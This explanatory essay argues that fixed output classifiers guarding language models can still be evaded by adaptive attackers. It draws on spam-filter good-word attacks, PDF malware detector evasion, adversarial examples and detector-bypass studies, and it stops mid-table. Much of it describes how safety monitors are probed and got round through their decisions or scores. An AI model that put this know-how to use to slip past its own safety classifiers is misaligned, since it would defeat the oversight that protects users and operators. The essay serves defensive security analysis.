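# Fixed output classifiers and adaptive attackers: why a monitor the user cannot reach can still be evaded

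## What an output classifier is, and why isolation seems to protect it

A large language model writes text in reply to a user's prompt. The companies that run these models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making chemical weapons, but some users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to answer anyway. As a second defence, most production systems pass prompts and replies through separate guard models that only classify text, according to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026). An output classifier is a guard model that scores each reply for harm and withholds it from the user if the score is too high. The model that writes the replies is called the guarded model.

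An output classifier looks hard to manipulate because users cannot talk to it and its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its scores) stay the same however many people try to get past it. Whether this makes it safe depends on what an attacker needs, which is easiest to see by following one request through the system.

### One request from prompt to reply

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. An input classifier scores each prompt, and the system blocks the request if the score is too high. Otherwise the guarded model starts writing, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and an output classifier scores the text as it grows. The system sends tokens to the user until the score crosses a set limit, then cuts the reply off.

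Other designs order the steps differently. In *DoubtProbe* (2026), which checks only the prompt, the check and the guarded model start together, and a buffer holds any finished text until the check is done. *AutoDefense* (2024), a filter made of several cooperating language models, reads the whole reply, then either passes it on or replaces it with a refusal. Waiting for the whole reply is safer, but users of chat products expect to see text as the model writes it, and Sharma and colleagues treated that as a requirement.

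The classifier has to score a reply before it is finished. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to predict at every token, from the text so far, whether the complete reply would be harmful. A single score over the limit ends the reply, so the highest score determines whether a reply is stopped. During training, they therefore moved gradually from using the score at each position to using the highest score up to that position.

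An output classifier may cut off a reply too late, after harmful text has already appeared. To check, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. For each reply the output classifier had caught, they kept only the text up to the token where the score first crossed the limit, and had a language model judge whether that text was already harmful. It was in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts, though this figure is approximate because a model did the grading. The system around a classifier can fail as well. During their human tests, a deployment error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. For a while, this made one report look like a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed harmful answers to most questions in a domain.

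What the user sees after a block varies by system. Some systems return a refusal. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Anthropic instead notifies the user and sends the request to a less capable model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes two kinds of check on replies. One reads the larger models' internal activations and can intervene while the model is still writing. The other scans the text of certain conversations and blocks unsafe output in real time. Attackers usually face other defenses besides the classifier. Both companies also train the guarded model to refuse, and OpenAI runs further detection offline after the conversation.

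### Scores, thresholds and three kinds of classifier

A classifier gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the system blocks text that scores above a set threshold. Any threshold can lead to two kinds of error. A false positive is harmless text that the classifier blocks, and a miss is harmful text that it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives, and reducing both requires a better classifier.

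That trade varies widely. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to human testers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which no company could ship. A later version, with new training data and recalibrated thresholds, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. To set those thresholds, the researchers tried many combinations for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the limits were an increase of 0.5 percentage points for longer conversations and a rate of 5% for single questions. On a test set for needless refusals, the limit was an increase of 5 points. They therefore chose the acceptable level of false positives in advance, but not the miss rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) likewise set most of their thresholds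 to a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. Their final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges over a month of real traffic.

A developer can also choose to err on the side of blocking. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with what it calls a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose. At first, the margin covered nearly all biology requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier later cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. A "fixed" classifier is therefore fixed only between updates. Its weights and threshold do not change in response to what users do, though the developer may replace it. A clear example is a public challenge in February 2025. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), explains that the company left its classifiers unchanged for the whole week so that participants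 would face a single fixed target.

Classifiers also differ in what they read. An input classifier reads only the user's prompt, an output classifier reads only the guarded model's reply, and an exchange classifier reads both together. Cunningham and colleagues built an exchange classifier that first scores the prompt alone, then scores the reply in batches of tokens, with the prompt included each time. They adopted it because some replies look harmless without the prompt. In their production system, a probe, which is a very simple classifier that works on the guarded model's internal activations, scores every exchange. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger exchange classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores decides those cases. Because a flag from the probe alone doesn't affect the user, the first stage can flag exchanges much more readily than the second.

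### The argument from isolation

An output classifier seems safe from manipulation because the user cannot reach it. A jailbreak is text that manipulates a language model when the model reads and acts on it, but the user's text goes to the guarded model and never to the classifier. The user also can't gradually weaken the classifier, because its weights are fixed and conversations don't change them.

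Part of this argument appears in published work. In *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) proposed a check in which a language model guesses what request a reply answers, and the system refuses if the guarded model would refuse the guessed request. One advantage they give is that the check should be harder to attack, because it works on the reply and attackers can manipulate only the prompt. They claim only that replies are "relatively harder" to manipulate, which is modest and probably right. *AutoDefense* goes further, arguing that filtering replies avoids the difficulty of handling many kinds of adversarial prompt, since the filter will catch the harmful reply even when the attack on the guarded model succeeds. *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the point. The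 stronger claim, that attackers have nothing to work on because the classifier's weights are fixed, is closer to a common intuition than to a published thesis.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* is more critical of response filters, arguing that the attack has already succeeded by the time the filter checks a reply. That is true of the attack on the guarded model, but less true of the system as a whole, because a harmful reply that the filter blocks reaches nobody.

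Isolation does provide two protections. The first is that nobody can argue with the classifier. The output classifier of Sharma and colleagues turns a reply into a number and writes no text, and its input does not include any false credential or sob story in the prompt. This protection is weaker in a filter like *AutoDefense*, which places the reply in a template beside the filter's own instructions, so that text from the guarded model and text from the developer arrive in one input. It is weaker again in an exchange classifier, which reads the user's words by design, though it still has no conversation with the user.

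The second is protection against poisoning through live feedback. If a detector keeps learning from its traffic, an attacker can feed it misleading examples that slowly shift what it classifies as harmless. A fixed classifier doesn't learn from traffic. Sharma and colleagues also had contractors supply the harmless training examples and kept user traffic out of them, so nobody could plant material there just by using the product. Attackers do influence the next version in one sense. After researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block it, but Anthropic chose what that classifier would learn. The new classifier raised more false alarms on routine coding.

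Both protections concern attempts to change the classifier or persuade it, and the argument wrongly assumes that an attacker must do one or the other. An evasion attack changes the classifier's input without changing the classifier itself.

### What the attacker has to find

The problem is short enough to write down. Let q be the harmful request the attacker wants answered, and x the prompt the attacker actually sends. The guarded model M produces a reply y = M(x). The output classifier gives it a score C(y), and the system blocks when the score exceeds the threshold t. Write H(q, y) = 1 when y is a harmful answer to q. The attacker then needs an x such that

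H(q, M(x)) = 1 and C(M(x)) < t.

Published definitions are similar. Wang and colleagues distinguish a prompt built against the bare model from one built against the model with its defence attached. For a defence that reads prompts, *DoubtProbe* assumes an attacker who maximises the probability that both the defence passes the prompt and the reply is harmful. The definition uses a probability because a language model usually samples its words, so the same prompt can produce different replies.

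Real systems add conditions. When the system streams its replies, the score has to stay below t at every token, or at least until the harmful part has been sent. An input classifier adds a requirement on x. An exchange classifier replaces C(y) with C(x, y). Each condition can shrink the set of prompts that work, sometimes greatly, but the form of the problem stays the same.

An attacker doesn't need to address the classifier C directly to evade it. The attacker chooses a prompt x, the guarded model turns x into an output y, and C turns y into a score. The score therefore depends on x, and the attacker searches for an x that produces a low score and a useful answer. Fixed weights help the attacker a little, because the function from x to the score stays the same between attempts. Apart from variation due to sampling, a prompt that gets through once will keep getting through until the developer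 changes something.

The problem has no solution if the classifier has no misses, or if the guarded model cannot write any of the texts that the classifier misses. Isolation ensures neither condition. The number of misses depends on the classifier's training and on its threshold, which is set by trading off misses against false positives. What the guarded model can write depends on that model, not on whether the classifier is isolated. Output classifiers also have a handicap specific to them. H takes the request q into account and C does not, so the classifier has to judge an answer without seeing the question.

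An attacker can still influence the reply, because the guarded model follows the user's instructions. The attacker can also generally tell what the classifier decided by whether an answer arrives.

### How much the attacker can see

How hard the search is depends on what the attacker can observe. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, separate three levels of access to the system under attack, and a fourth, no access at all, completes the scale. Applied to a classifier, the levels look like this:

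| Level of access | What the attacker has | How the search can proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | The weights and internal states | Calculate which changes to a text lower its score |
| Scores | The number for each attempt | See whether a change helped, even when the system still blocks |
| Decision-only | Blocked or not blocked | Trial and error |
| None | Nothing before the real attempt | Build the attack on another system and hope that it transfers |

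An ordinary user of a commercial chatbot has decision-only access. A notice that the system has rerouted a request, such as the one Fable 5 gives, states the classifier's decision explicitly. An attacker's access to the classifier can also differ from their access to the model it guards. For example, an attacker might have a full copy of a publicly released classifier that guards a model whose weights are secret.

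An attacker's knowledge of how a defence works is separate from their access to its output. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which describes a prompt-rewriting defence, distinguishes attackers who are unaware of any defence, those who know that one is running, and those who know its exact rule. Its experiments test only the first kind, and it does not claim to withstand the last. Nasr and colleagues hold that a test has to assume a much stronger attacker who knows the design, has a large computing budget, and is adaptive, meaning that they change strategy in response to the particular defence. They take the assumption from cryptography, where it dates to the 1880s. An attacker can be adaptive with any level of output access above none, including decision-only access.

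The experiments of Wang and colleagues include a comparison of the bottom two levels. They ran an automated attack, which revises its prompt after each answer, in two ways. In the first, it developed prompts against the undefended model, and they then tried those prompts on the defended one. In the second, it developed prompts against the defended system, using only what that system returned. They counted the defence as successful unless a GPT-4 judge gave the reply the highest possible rating for harm. With Vicuna-13B, an open model with little safety training, their defence succeeded 94% of the time in the first test and 56% in the second. With GPT-3.5-turbo the rate fell from 88% to 76%, and with Llama-2-13B from 98% to 94%. The test had only 50 harmful requests, so the Llama drop amounts to two requests, and all three models are old. Without the defence, the rates were 8%, 36% and 64%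 respectively, so it still helped in every case. A simpler check, in which GPT-3.5-turbo rated the harmfulness of its own reply, did worse. It succeeded 66% of the time against prompts developed on the undefended model and 46% against an attack that had access to its verdicts, ten points better than no check.

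## How spammers and malware authors evaded fixed detectors

Spammers had to get past fixed classifiers about twenty years before jailbreakers did. In the early 2000s, email users began to install statistical filters, which learn from sorted mail which words are typical of spam. A spammer could not change the filter's weights or talk to it, only choose what to write in the next email. Controlling only the input was often enough to evade detection, for spammers and later for people attacking malware detectors, though how easily depended on the detector and on what the attacker could find out about it. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the study of such attacks to work on spam in 2004, ten years before the better-known discovery that imperceptible changes to a picture can fool a neural network.

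Paul Graham, a programmer who did much to popularise the filters, made a serious argument that they would win. He held that spammers could get past them only by adding innocent words or using fewer incriminating ones. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported that his own filter still caught over 99.7% of his spam and that both tricks were failing. Disguising a word made it stronger evidence of spam, and his filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 but "V1agra" 0.9998, since hardly anyone writes the second form in legitimate mail. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) quotes Graham's earlier view that the useful innocent words are the names of a person's friends and the terms of their work, which differ for every recipient and which spammers cannot find out.

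This is a better argument than the one from isolation, which relies on the spammer being unable to touch the filter. It depends instead on the spammer lacking a particular piece of information, and other people could check whether that is true.

### A small filter, worked through

The two types of filter that Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied in 2005 come down to the same arithmetic. Every word has a weight, which is positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the sum is above a threshold. In a naive Bayes filter, the most popular type at the time, the weights come from counting:

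weight = log (share of spam that contains the word ÷ share of legitimate mail that contains it)

"Naive" refers to the assumption that words turn up independently of one another, which is what lets the filter simply add.

The figures in this example are invented. If "refinance" appears in 2.4% of spam and 0.2% of legitimate mail, the ratio is 12, and the word's weight is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 2.5. If "meeting" appears in 2% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, its weight is about −0.9. The threshold is 4.

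| Words in the message | Sum of weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| refinance, cheap, click, offer, now | 2.5 + 1.5 + 1.2 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 6.5 | Blocked |
| The same five, plus meeting, attached, Tuesday, thanks | 6.5 − 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.7 − 0.6 = 3.5 | Delivered |

Both rows have the same filter and the same offer to refinance, and the recipient can read the second email as easily as the first. In the notation of the previous section, the spammer has found a text y with C(y) < t that still conveys the offer. Wittel and Wu noted in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004) that a filter they had beaten this way was working as its designers intended when it passed messages with many good features and few bad ones.

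A stricter threshold doesn't help much. With a threshold of 3, the filter would catch the padded message, but one more word with a weight of −0.6 brings the sum down to 2.9, and the stricter threshold also blocks more genuine mail. The filter does get some protection from the fact that most words are useless to the spammer. A word picked at random from a dictionary has usually never appeared in the recipient's mail, so its weight is close to zero. If other spammers have already padded their messages with it, its weight is positive and adding it raises the sum. The spammer therefore has to find out which words have large negative weights in this filter.

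### Guessing the words and testing them

John Graham-Cumming, who worked on the POPFile spam filter, tried two ways of finding words that would get spam past it and presented the results at a conference in 2004. He first added random words to a short spam message, and POPFile delivered 0.04% of the resulting messages. He then gave the imaginary spammer feedback. Each message carried a web bug, a remote image that notifies the sender when the recipient's email program loads it. Whenever a message got through, a second statistical filter learned from the random words in it. After 10,000 messages to a single user, Graham-Cumming had a small set of words that would get a spam message past POPFile.

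He called this attack impractical, and for one mailbox it plainly was. Turning off remote images also defeats it. But the experiment separates access to a filter from feedback about its decisions. The sender could not reach POPFile in either attack, but in the second the sender could tell which messages had got through.

A spammer may not even have needed 10,000 messages to find a recipient's good words. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, quotes a suggestion by Skip Montanaro, a fellow member of a programmers' mailing list, that a spammer could take words from Graham-Cumming's web pages and public posts, since the programs that harvest email addresses visit those pages anyway. Although this was a suggestion rather than an experiment, it points to a gap in Graham's claim that spammers had no way to learn those words, because some people publish many of them.

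Filters also differed in how easily they could be evaded. Wittel and Wu added between 10 and 400 words to one short spam message, making 1,000 variants at each length, and ran them through two filters, CRM114 and SpamBayes. CRM114 caught every variant. SpamBayes, which can also rate a message as unsure, did badly when the added words came from a list of common English words. With 50 such words, it rated 984 of the 1,000 variants as unsure and none as legitimate. With 100 it passed 943 as legitimate, and with 200 it passed them all. Graham-Cumming's later summary, that 50 words were enough to get past SpamBayes, overstates the result. Random dictionary words were less effective, with 269 variants passing at 200 words. Adding the original spam to the training data helped only a little, as 735 variants with 100 common words still passed.

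These results come from a single message with very little header information. Critics objected to that because real filters use headers heavily. The results are weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed, but better evidence that two fixed filters, both out of the attacker's reach, can perform very differently against the same attack. The difference may be partly because CRM114 looked at sequences of words as well as single words, though Wittel and Wu didn't test that.

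In the larger experiment, Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate, and tested them on 10,000 later ones. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but chooses them jointly to separate the two kinds of mail as well as possible. They then asked how many added words it would take to get half of the blocked spam through.

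For a spammer with no access to the filter, they compared word frequencies in public text, such as news articles and Usenet posts, with frequencies in an archive of spam, and picked words that were much more common in the public text. For a spammer who could send test messages, they designed a search that needs only the filter's verdict on each message. It starts with one email that the filter delivers and one that it blocks, then changes the first into the second one word at a time until the verdict flips. The result is a message that the filter only just blocks. If adding a single word gets that message through, the word must have a negative weight. A longer version of the search also ranks the words by strength.

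| How the spammer chose words | Words needed, naive Bayes (test messages) | Words needed, maximum entropy (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Public word lists only | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words the search found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words the search found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The top row somewhat overstates the spammer's success because it gives the best of four public sources for each filter, and the best source for one filter was the worst for the other. A spammer who picked the wrong source would have needed 257 words against naive Bayes and 735 against maximum entropy. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, as Graham-Cumming had already found in 2004.

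Lowd and Meek also tested how much of the blocked spam could get through with up to 100 added words per message. They drew the words from lists of 1,000 and stopped adding them once the message got through. The naive Bayes filter let through 62.5% of the spam it had been blocking with words from the quicker search, and 87.2% with the stronger words. The maximum entropy filter let through more than 99.7% with either list.

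The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than the naive Bayes filter on ordinary mail, with 31% fewer misses, so an ordinary accuracy test would have favored it. But it was easier to beat for anyone who could test it, because it put a lot of weight on a few words. Adding its most innocent word took the typical blocked spam 63% of the way to passing, compared with 13% for the naive Bayes filter. When the researchers trained a version with smaller weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

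Whether 60,000 test messages is a lot depends on what the spammer gains from them. Lowd and Meek point out that sending 100,000 would be reasonable to find a word list that gets ten million emails past a filter, while 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Their filters had a false positive rate of 10%, far higher than an email provider would accept, although some of that came from users' labelling mistakes. In a brief trial at 5%, the filters were more vulnerable, so the high rate did not make the attack look easier than it was. The worked example would suggest the same result, since with a higher threshold the added words don't have to lower the spam score as much. Frequent retraining was the only remedy the researchers found effective.

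Graham-Cumming also tested a poisoning attack that doesn't work on a fixed filter. He flooded a filter that retrained itself on its own verdicts with spam messages that each contained one meaningless eight-letter word. Each new word slightly lowered the spam probability of all the others, and the share of real spam that the filter caught fell from 99.80% to just under 97%. But it took 341,700 junk messages to get 101 real spam messages delivered, and a filter that didn't learn automatically from its own verdicts would have been immune. Fixing the weights therefore prevents this impractical attack, but not the one that needed only a few dozen words.

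Biggio and Roli describe how, from 2005, spammers also put their text inside attached pictures, where a word filter could not read it. Filter makers responded by storing signatures of known spam pictures and extracting the text from suspicious ones. Spammers then covered the pictures with random noise, much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. The next detectors were trained on the visual features of images. Image spam has since declined, but spammers went on inventing other tricks.

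### Files that still have to work

Spammers can add words to an email with little effect on its message, because human readers skip them. Malware is harder to alter, since a careless edit may stop the file from working. Much of the research on evading malware detectors used PDF documents. A PDF file is a tree of objects such as pages, fonts, images and scripts, and a malicious one contains code that exploits a flaw in the program that opens it. Many detectors judge a file by its structure alone, because opening every suspicious file on an isolated computer to see what it does is slow.

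In work first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, replaced trial and error with calculation. Their detectors counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurred in a file. Call the list of counts x, the original malicious file x⁰, and the detector's score g(x). The attacker then wants to

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max and x ≥ x⁰.

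Here d is the total number of added keywords and d_max is its limit. The condition x ≥ x⁰ means the attacker can add keywords but not remove them, because adding an object is easy but removing one could break the file. To solve the problem, the attacker repeatedly calculates the gradient of g, which shows how each count affects the score, and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest.

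When a detector adds up weights, its gradient is the list of weights. The attack therefore keeps adding the keyword with the most benign weight until that keyword's count reaches the maximum allowed, then moves on to the next one. This is the good word attack without the guessing. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, such a detector almost always missed the malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. An attacker who knew the features and the type of detector, but not its weights, did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files labelled with the real detector's verdicts and calculating the changes on the substitute.

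Neural networks at first seemed much more robust. Biggio and colleagues explain that a network's score can be almost flat far from the threshold, so the gradient gives no useful direction and the attack stops after a few steps. They then added a second term to the objective that rewards likeness to known harmless files, which gave the attack a useful direction even where the score was flat. The networks had looked robust largely because the first attack was poor, so a defence that survives an attack designed for something else may still be vulnerable.

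The researchers changed lists of counts but did not build PDF files to match them. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) criticize the study for this in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*. The omission matters because the features of a real file depend on each other. For example, adding a page changes the file's size and the relative position of everything in it.

Two of Biggio's co-authors, Šrndić and Laskov, dealt with this problem the following year by attacking a real service in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*. PDFrate was a website that scored any uploaded PDF from 0% to 100% malicious, using the votes of 1,000 decision trees. They knew 135 of its 202 features from published documentation and could alter 68 of them, though they could only increase about half of those. They put filler in a part of the file that PDF readers skip but PDFrate counted. This left the malicious part unchanged,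 and a separate analysis service confirmed that every file was still dangerous.

The researchers prepared the files offline, using substitute detectors, and sent PDFrate only the finished versions. Of the 100 original malicious files, 97 had scored 100%, as expected, because PDFrate had been trained on all of them. After modification, the median score was between 28% and 42%, depending on the method and on what the researchers allowed themselves to know. In five of the six variants, at least three quarters of the files would have evaded detection at a threshold of 50%.

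Extra knowledge made surprisingly little difference. With knowledge of the features alone, the better method lowered the median to about a third. Adding PDFrate's training data and its exact type of classifier lowered it to 28%. Attacks still worked when they were calculated on a substitute that copied PDFrate poorly. That substitute was trained on other PDFs and classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly, where guessing would get about half.

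To counter evasion, PDFrate's designers had proposed adding some malicious files to the training data, altered in the way they expected attackers to alter them. Šrndić and Laskov rebuilt this defence on a local copy of the detector and confirmed that it worked very well against the expected attack. Against their own attack, detection accuracy fell below 10%. When they trained the detector on examples of their attack, it resisted that one too. The defence therefore depended on the defender foreseeing the attack.

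Xu and colleagues changed files at random instead of calculating which changes to make. They attacked a reimplementation of PDFrate and a second detector, Hidost, which its designers had built to resist evasion. When the designers tested Hidost against the strongest imitation attack they could conceive of, the number of misses among 5,000 malicious files rose only from 28 to 30.

The search, which is modelled on evolution, starts with one malicious file and makes 48 variants by randomly deleting, inserting or replacing objects, using objects from three harmless PDFs. It opens each variant in a virtual machine to check that it still contacts the same internet addresses as the original, and discards those that don't. The detector scores the rest, and the search builds the next generation from the promising ones, for up to 20 generations. The attacker needs the scores and a rough idea of which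 kind of features the detector uses, but doesn't need to know its weights or training data.

The search succeeded for all 500 malicious files against both detectors. On one desktop computer, it took just under six days against PDFrate (about 16 minutes per file) and about two days against Hidost (about 5 minutes per file), even though Hidost was designed to resist evasion.

In one case, a file's PDFrate score fell from 0.998 to 0.43 after the search inserted some ordinary pages. The number of fonts mattered most. Most malicious files in the training data had no fonts because they contained no text, while almost every genuine document has at least one. The detector had learned a real pattern, but the search could exploit it because malware still works with fonts added.

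Xu and colleagues also tested each detector on the files that had evaded the other. Variants developed against Hidost evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 originals, although the search that produced them had never queried PDFrate. Only two of those developed against PDFrate evaded Hidost, so someone who had run only that test would have concluded that evasion hardly ever transfers between the detectors.

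The 100% success rate needs qualification. The 500 files came from an archive of 10,980, most of which the researchers dropped because they showed no network activity in the virtual machine. The researchers also kept only files that both detectors had originally caught, and Hidost had caught 502 of the 1,384 that were otherwise suitable. The search depended on receiving a score for every variant. Xu and colleagues accept that hiding the scores would make the search much harder and might make it infeasible, though they doubt that this would stop an attacker who could train a similar detector. They also assumed a fixed classifier that the operator would not adapt in response to the attempts.

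### How much of this applies to language models

Spam filters and PDF detectors classified objects by features that usually accompany harm, and attackers could change some of those features while keeping the harm. An output classifier labels a reply by its text, so the same kind of evasion is possible in principle. Attackers also don't need inside information to know what to change. Biggio and Roli argue that even attackers described as having "zero knowledge" of a detector know what task it performs and roughly what kind of data it takes as input. Šrndić and Laskov had to reconstruct 135 features from documentation, whereas anyone can see that an output classifier works on words.

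An output classifier has a big advantage over a spam filter because the attacker doesn't write the text it classifies. A spammer can put "Tuesday" directly into an email, but a chatbot user can only prompt the guarded model, which writes the output and has itself been trained to refuse harmful requests. This makes it much harder to make the precise, one-word-at-a-time changes that Lowd and Meek's search relied on.

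It is also harder for someone attacking an output classifier to check whether they have succeeded. Xu and colleagues could test automatically, 1,000 times an hour, whether a file still did its damage. There is no comparable test for an answer about making a weapon. An attacker without the relevant training may not notice that a reply that got past the classifier has lost a crucial step, and testing the instructions by following them could be dangerous.

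Graham observed that spam has to be blunt because it must persuade strangers who never asked for it, and that forcing spammers to use neutral language might put most of them out of business. By contrast, someone who jailbreaks a model reads the reply themselves and wants it enough to tolerate odd wording. The reply can therefore differ much more from typical harmful text and still be useful to them.

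The biggest difference is the attacker's access to the detector. When a detector runs on the user's own machine, as antivirus software does, an attacker can install a copy and test it indefinitely without the maker seeing the failed attempts. Xu and colleagues worked this way, using local copies of both detectors. When a classifier runs on the company's servers, every attempt goes through them, so staff can notice a pattern and close the account. A chatbot user also normally sees only the verdict, not a score like the one PDFrate showed.

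Running on its owners' server was not enough to protect PDFrate, however. Šrndić and Laskov evaded it with files they had prepared entirely elsewhere. They could do this because its designers had published most of its features and one of its training sets was public. Companies that run language models can keep more of this information private.

Output classifiers are also far better than a sum of word weights. Adding a few cheerful words to the end of a reply should not defeat a model that processes the reply in context, just as Wittel and Wu's lists did not defeat CRM114. But attackers' tools for rewriting text have improved too. In 2003 Graham thought that rewriting a message in less incriminating language was the only trick likely to succeed, and he did not expect spammers' software to manage it: "It would take AI to do that." Anyone who attacks an output classifier has such a program,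 because the guarded model can rephrase its own answers.

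## Why trained detectors leave gaps an attacker can use

The PDF detector Hidost missed very few malicious files in its designers' own tests, yet Xu and colleagues got all of their malicious files past it. Both results can be right, because a test on sampled files estimates a detector's average error rate, while an attacker searches for inputs the detector gets wrong.

### Average error and worst-case error

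Developers train a classifier by adjusting its weights to reduce its average error on labelled examples, then measure how often it misses harmful examples they held back. If those harmful replies y come from a test distribution D, the developers are estimating

miss rate = P(C(y) < t), for y drawn from D.

The attacker doesn't draw from D. Let R be the set of harmful replies that the attacker can get the guarded model to write. The attack is possible if

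C(y) < t for at least one y in R.

This can hold even when the miss rate is tiny, because the replies that the classifier misses may rarely appear in D. Training then does little to fix these misses, because such rare replies add almost nothing to the average.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, studied the difference on an artificial problem. Each data point lies on one of two spheres in 500-dimensional space, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere. They trained a neural network on 50 million points and saw no errors when they tested it on 20 million random ones. Then they started from ordinary points and moved along the sphere in the direction that most increased the network's error. On the inner sphere, they found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000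 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong are called adversarial examples.

A simpler network in the same study shows how this can happen. It multiplies the square of each coordinate (after a rotation) by a learned coefficient, adds up the results, and assigns the point to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. It classifies every point correctly only if all 500 coefficients lie between about 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 coefficients were outside that range, yet it again made no errors on 20 million random test points. Gilmer and colleagues estimated the true error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. A random point's length is spread over all 500 coordinates, so coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can pick a point with nearly all its length along one coordinate that has a bad coefficient.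 When the researchers trained this network starting from a perfect solution, the average loss fell, the worst-case loss rose, and adversarial examples reappeared after 1,000 steps.

They also proved a limit that holds for any classifier on this problem. If it gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

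where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives about 0.21. Cutting errors ten-thousandfold therefore only doubles the distance an attacker has to cover.

Researchers dispute how far this carries over to real data. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the argument to any class of data that takes up enough of its space. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) answers that a robust classifier can exist when the data are concentrated in small regions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, concludes that geometry alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples. Even on the spheres, the simpler network found the perfect solution, with no gaps, when it had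 50 million training points instead of one million. So gaps aren't mathematically necessary, but a low test error rate is poor evidence that there are none.

Guard models that read text can score lower just because the test prompts are new. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model on public benchmarks at 91.0%, scored 33.8% on 145 newly written prompts. Granite Guardian, a less accurate model, lost only 6.5 points. But a Granite Guardian model of the same size did poorly under attack in another study. *Poly-Guard* (2025) took harmful examples that five guard models had all caught and altered them to evade detection. The altered versions got past Granite Guardian more than 90% of the time on average, compared with over 60% for two of the other models. The two studies may have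 used different versions of Granite Guardian, but holding up on new prompts and holding up under attack are evidently separate properties.

A detector can also rank texts well but fail at the threshold its operator has chosen. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, built one that learns what safe inputs look like in a language model's internal activations and flags unusual ones. On Llama 3 8B, given one safe and one unsafe input, it scored the unsafe one higher about 94% of the time. They then ran an automated attack on the model with 50 harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 49, and the detector flagged none of the 50. Their explanation is that the 94% was measured on a fixed set of inputs, whereas an attack changes its inputs until they fall below one particular threshold. This attack never used the detector's score and only tried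 to stop the model refusing, so the result is as much evidence of the detector's weakness on unfamiliar attacks as of deliberate evasion.

### Ten detectors of manipulated images

By 2017, researchers had tried for several years to build image classifiers that adversarial examples couldn't fool, without much success. Some tried instead to detect the manipulated images and reject them, which looked easier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers on two standard datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object.

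Their attack starts from an image x and looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′).

The first term keeps the change small. The second, ℓ, is low when the classifier gives the wrong label that the attacker wants, and c sets the balance between the two terms. Carlini and Wagner included the detector's output in ℓ, so that the same search fooled the classifier and evaded the detector. In the table, "more change" means a greater distance between x and x′ than the attack needed without a detector.

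| What the detector relied on | Attack that ignored the detector | Attack that took it into account |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "manipulated" label in the image classifier | Caught 98.5% on digits | Always succeeded, with 10% more change |
| A second network that reads the image | 98% accurate on digits | Always succeeded, with about 10% more change |
| A second network that reads the classifier's inner layers | Caught 81% of altered photos, but also flagged 28% of genuine ones | Succeeded with 34% more change, still invisible |
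| Unusual activity in the minor components of an image | Worked on digits, not on photos | Succeeded by leaving those components alone |
| Letting the classifier see only an image's main components | No separate test | Easier to fool than an ordinary unprotected network |
| Unusual statistics in the inner layers | Caught 62% of altered digits at its first stage, but also flagged 37% of genuine ones | Not needed |
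| A statistical difference between batches of images | Found no difference | Not needed |
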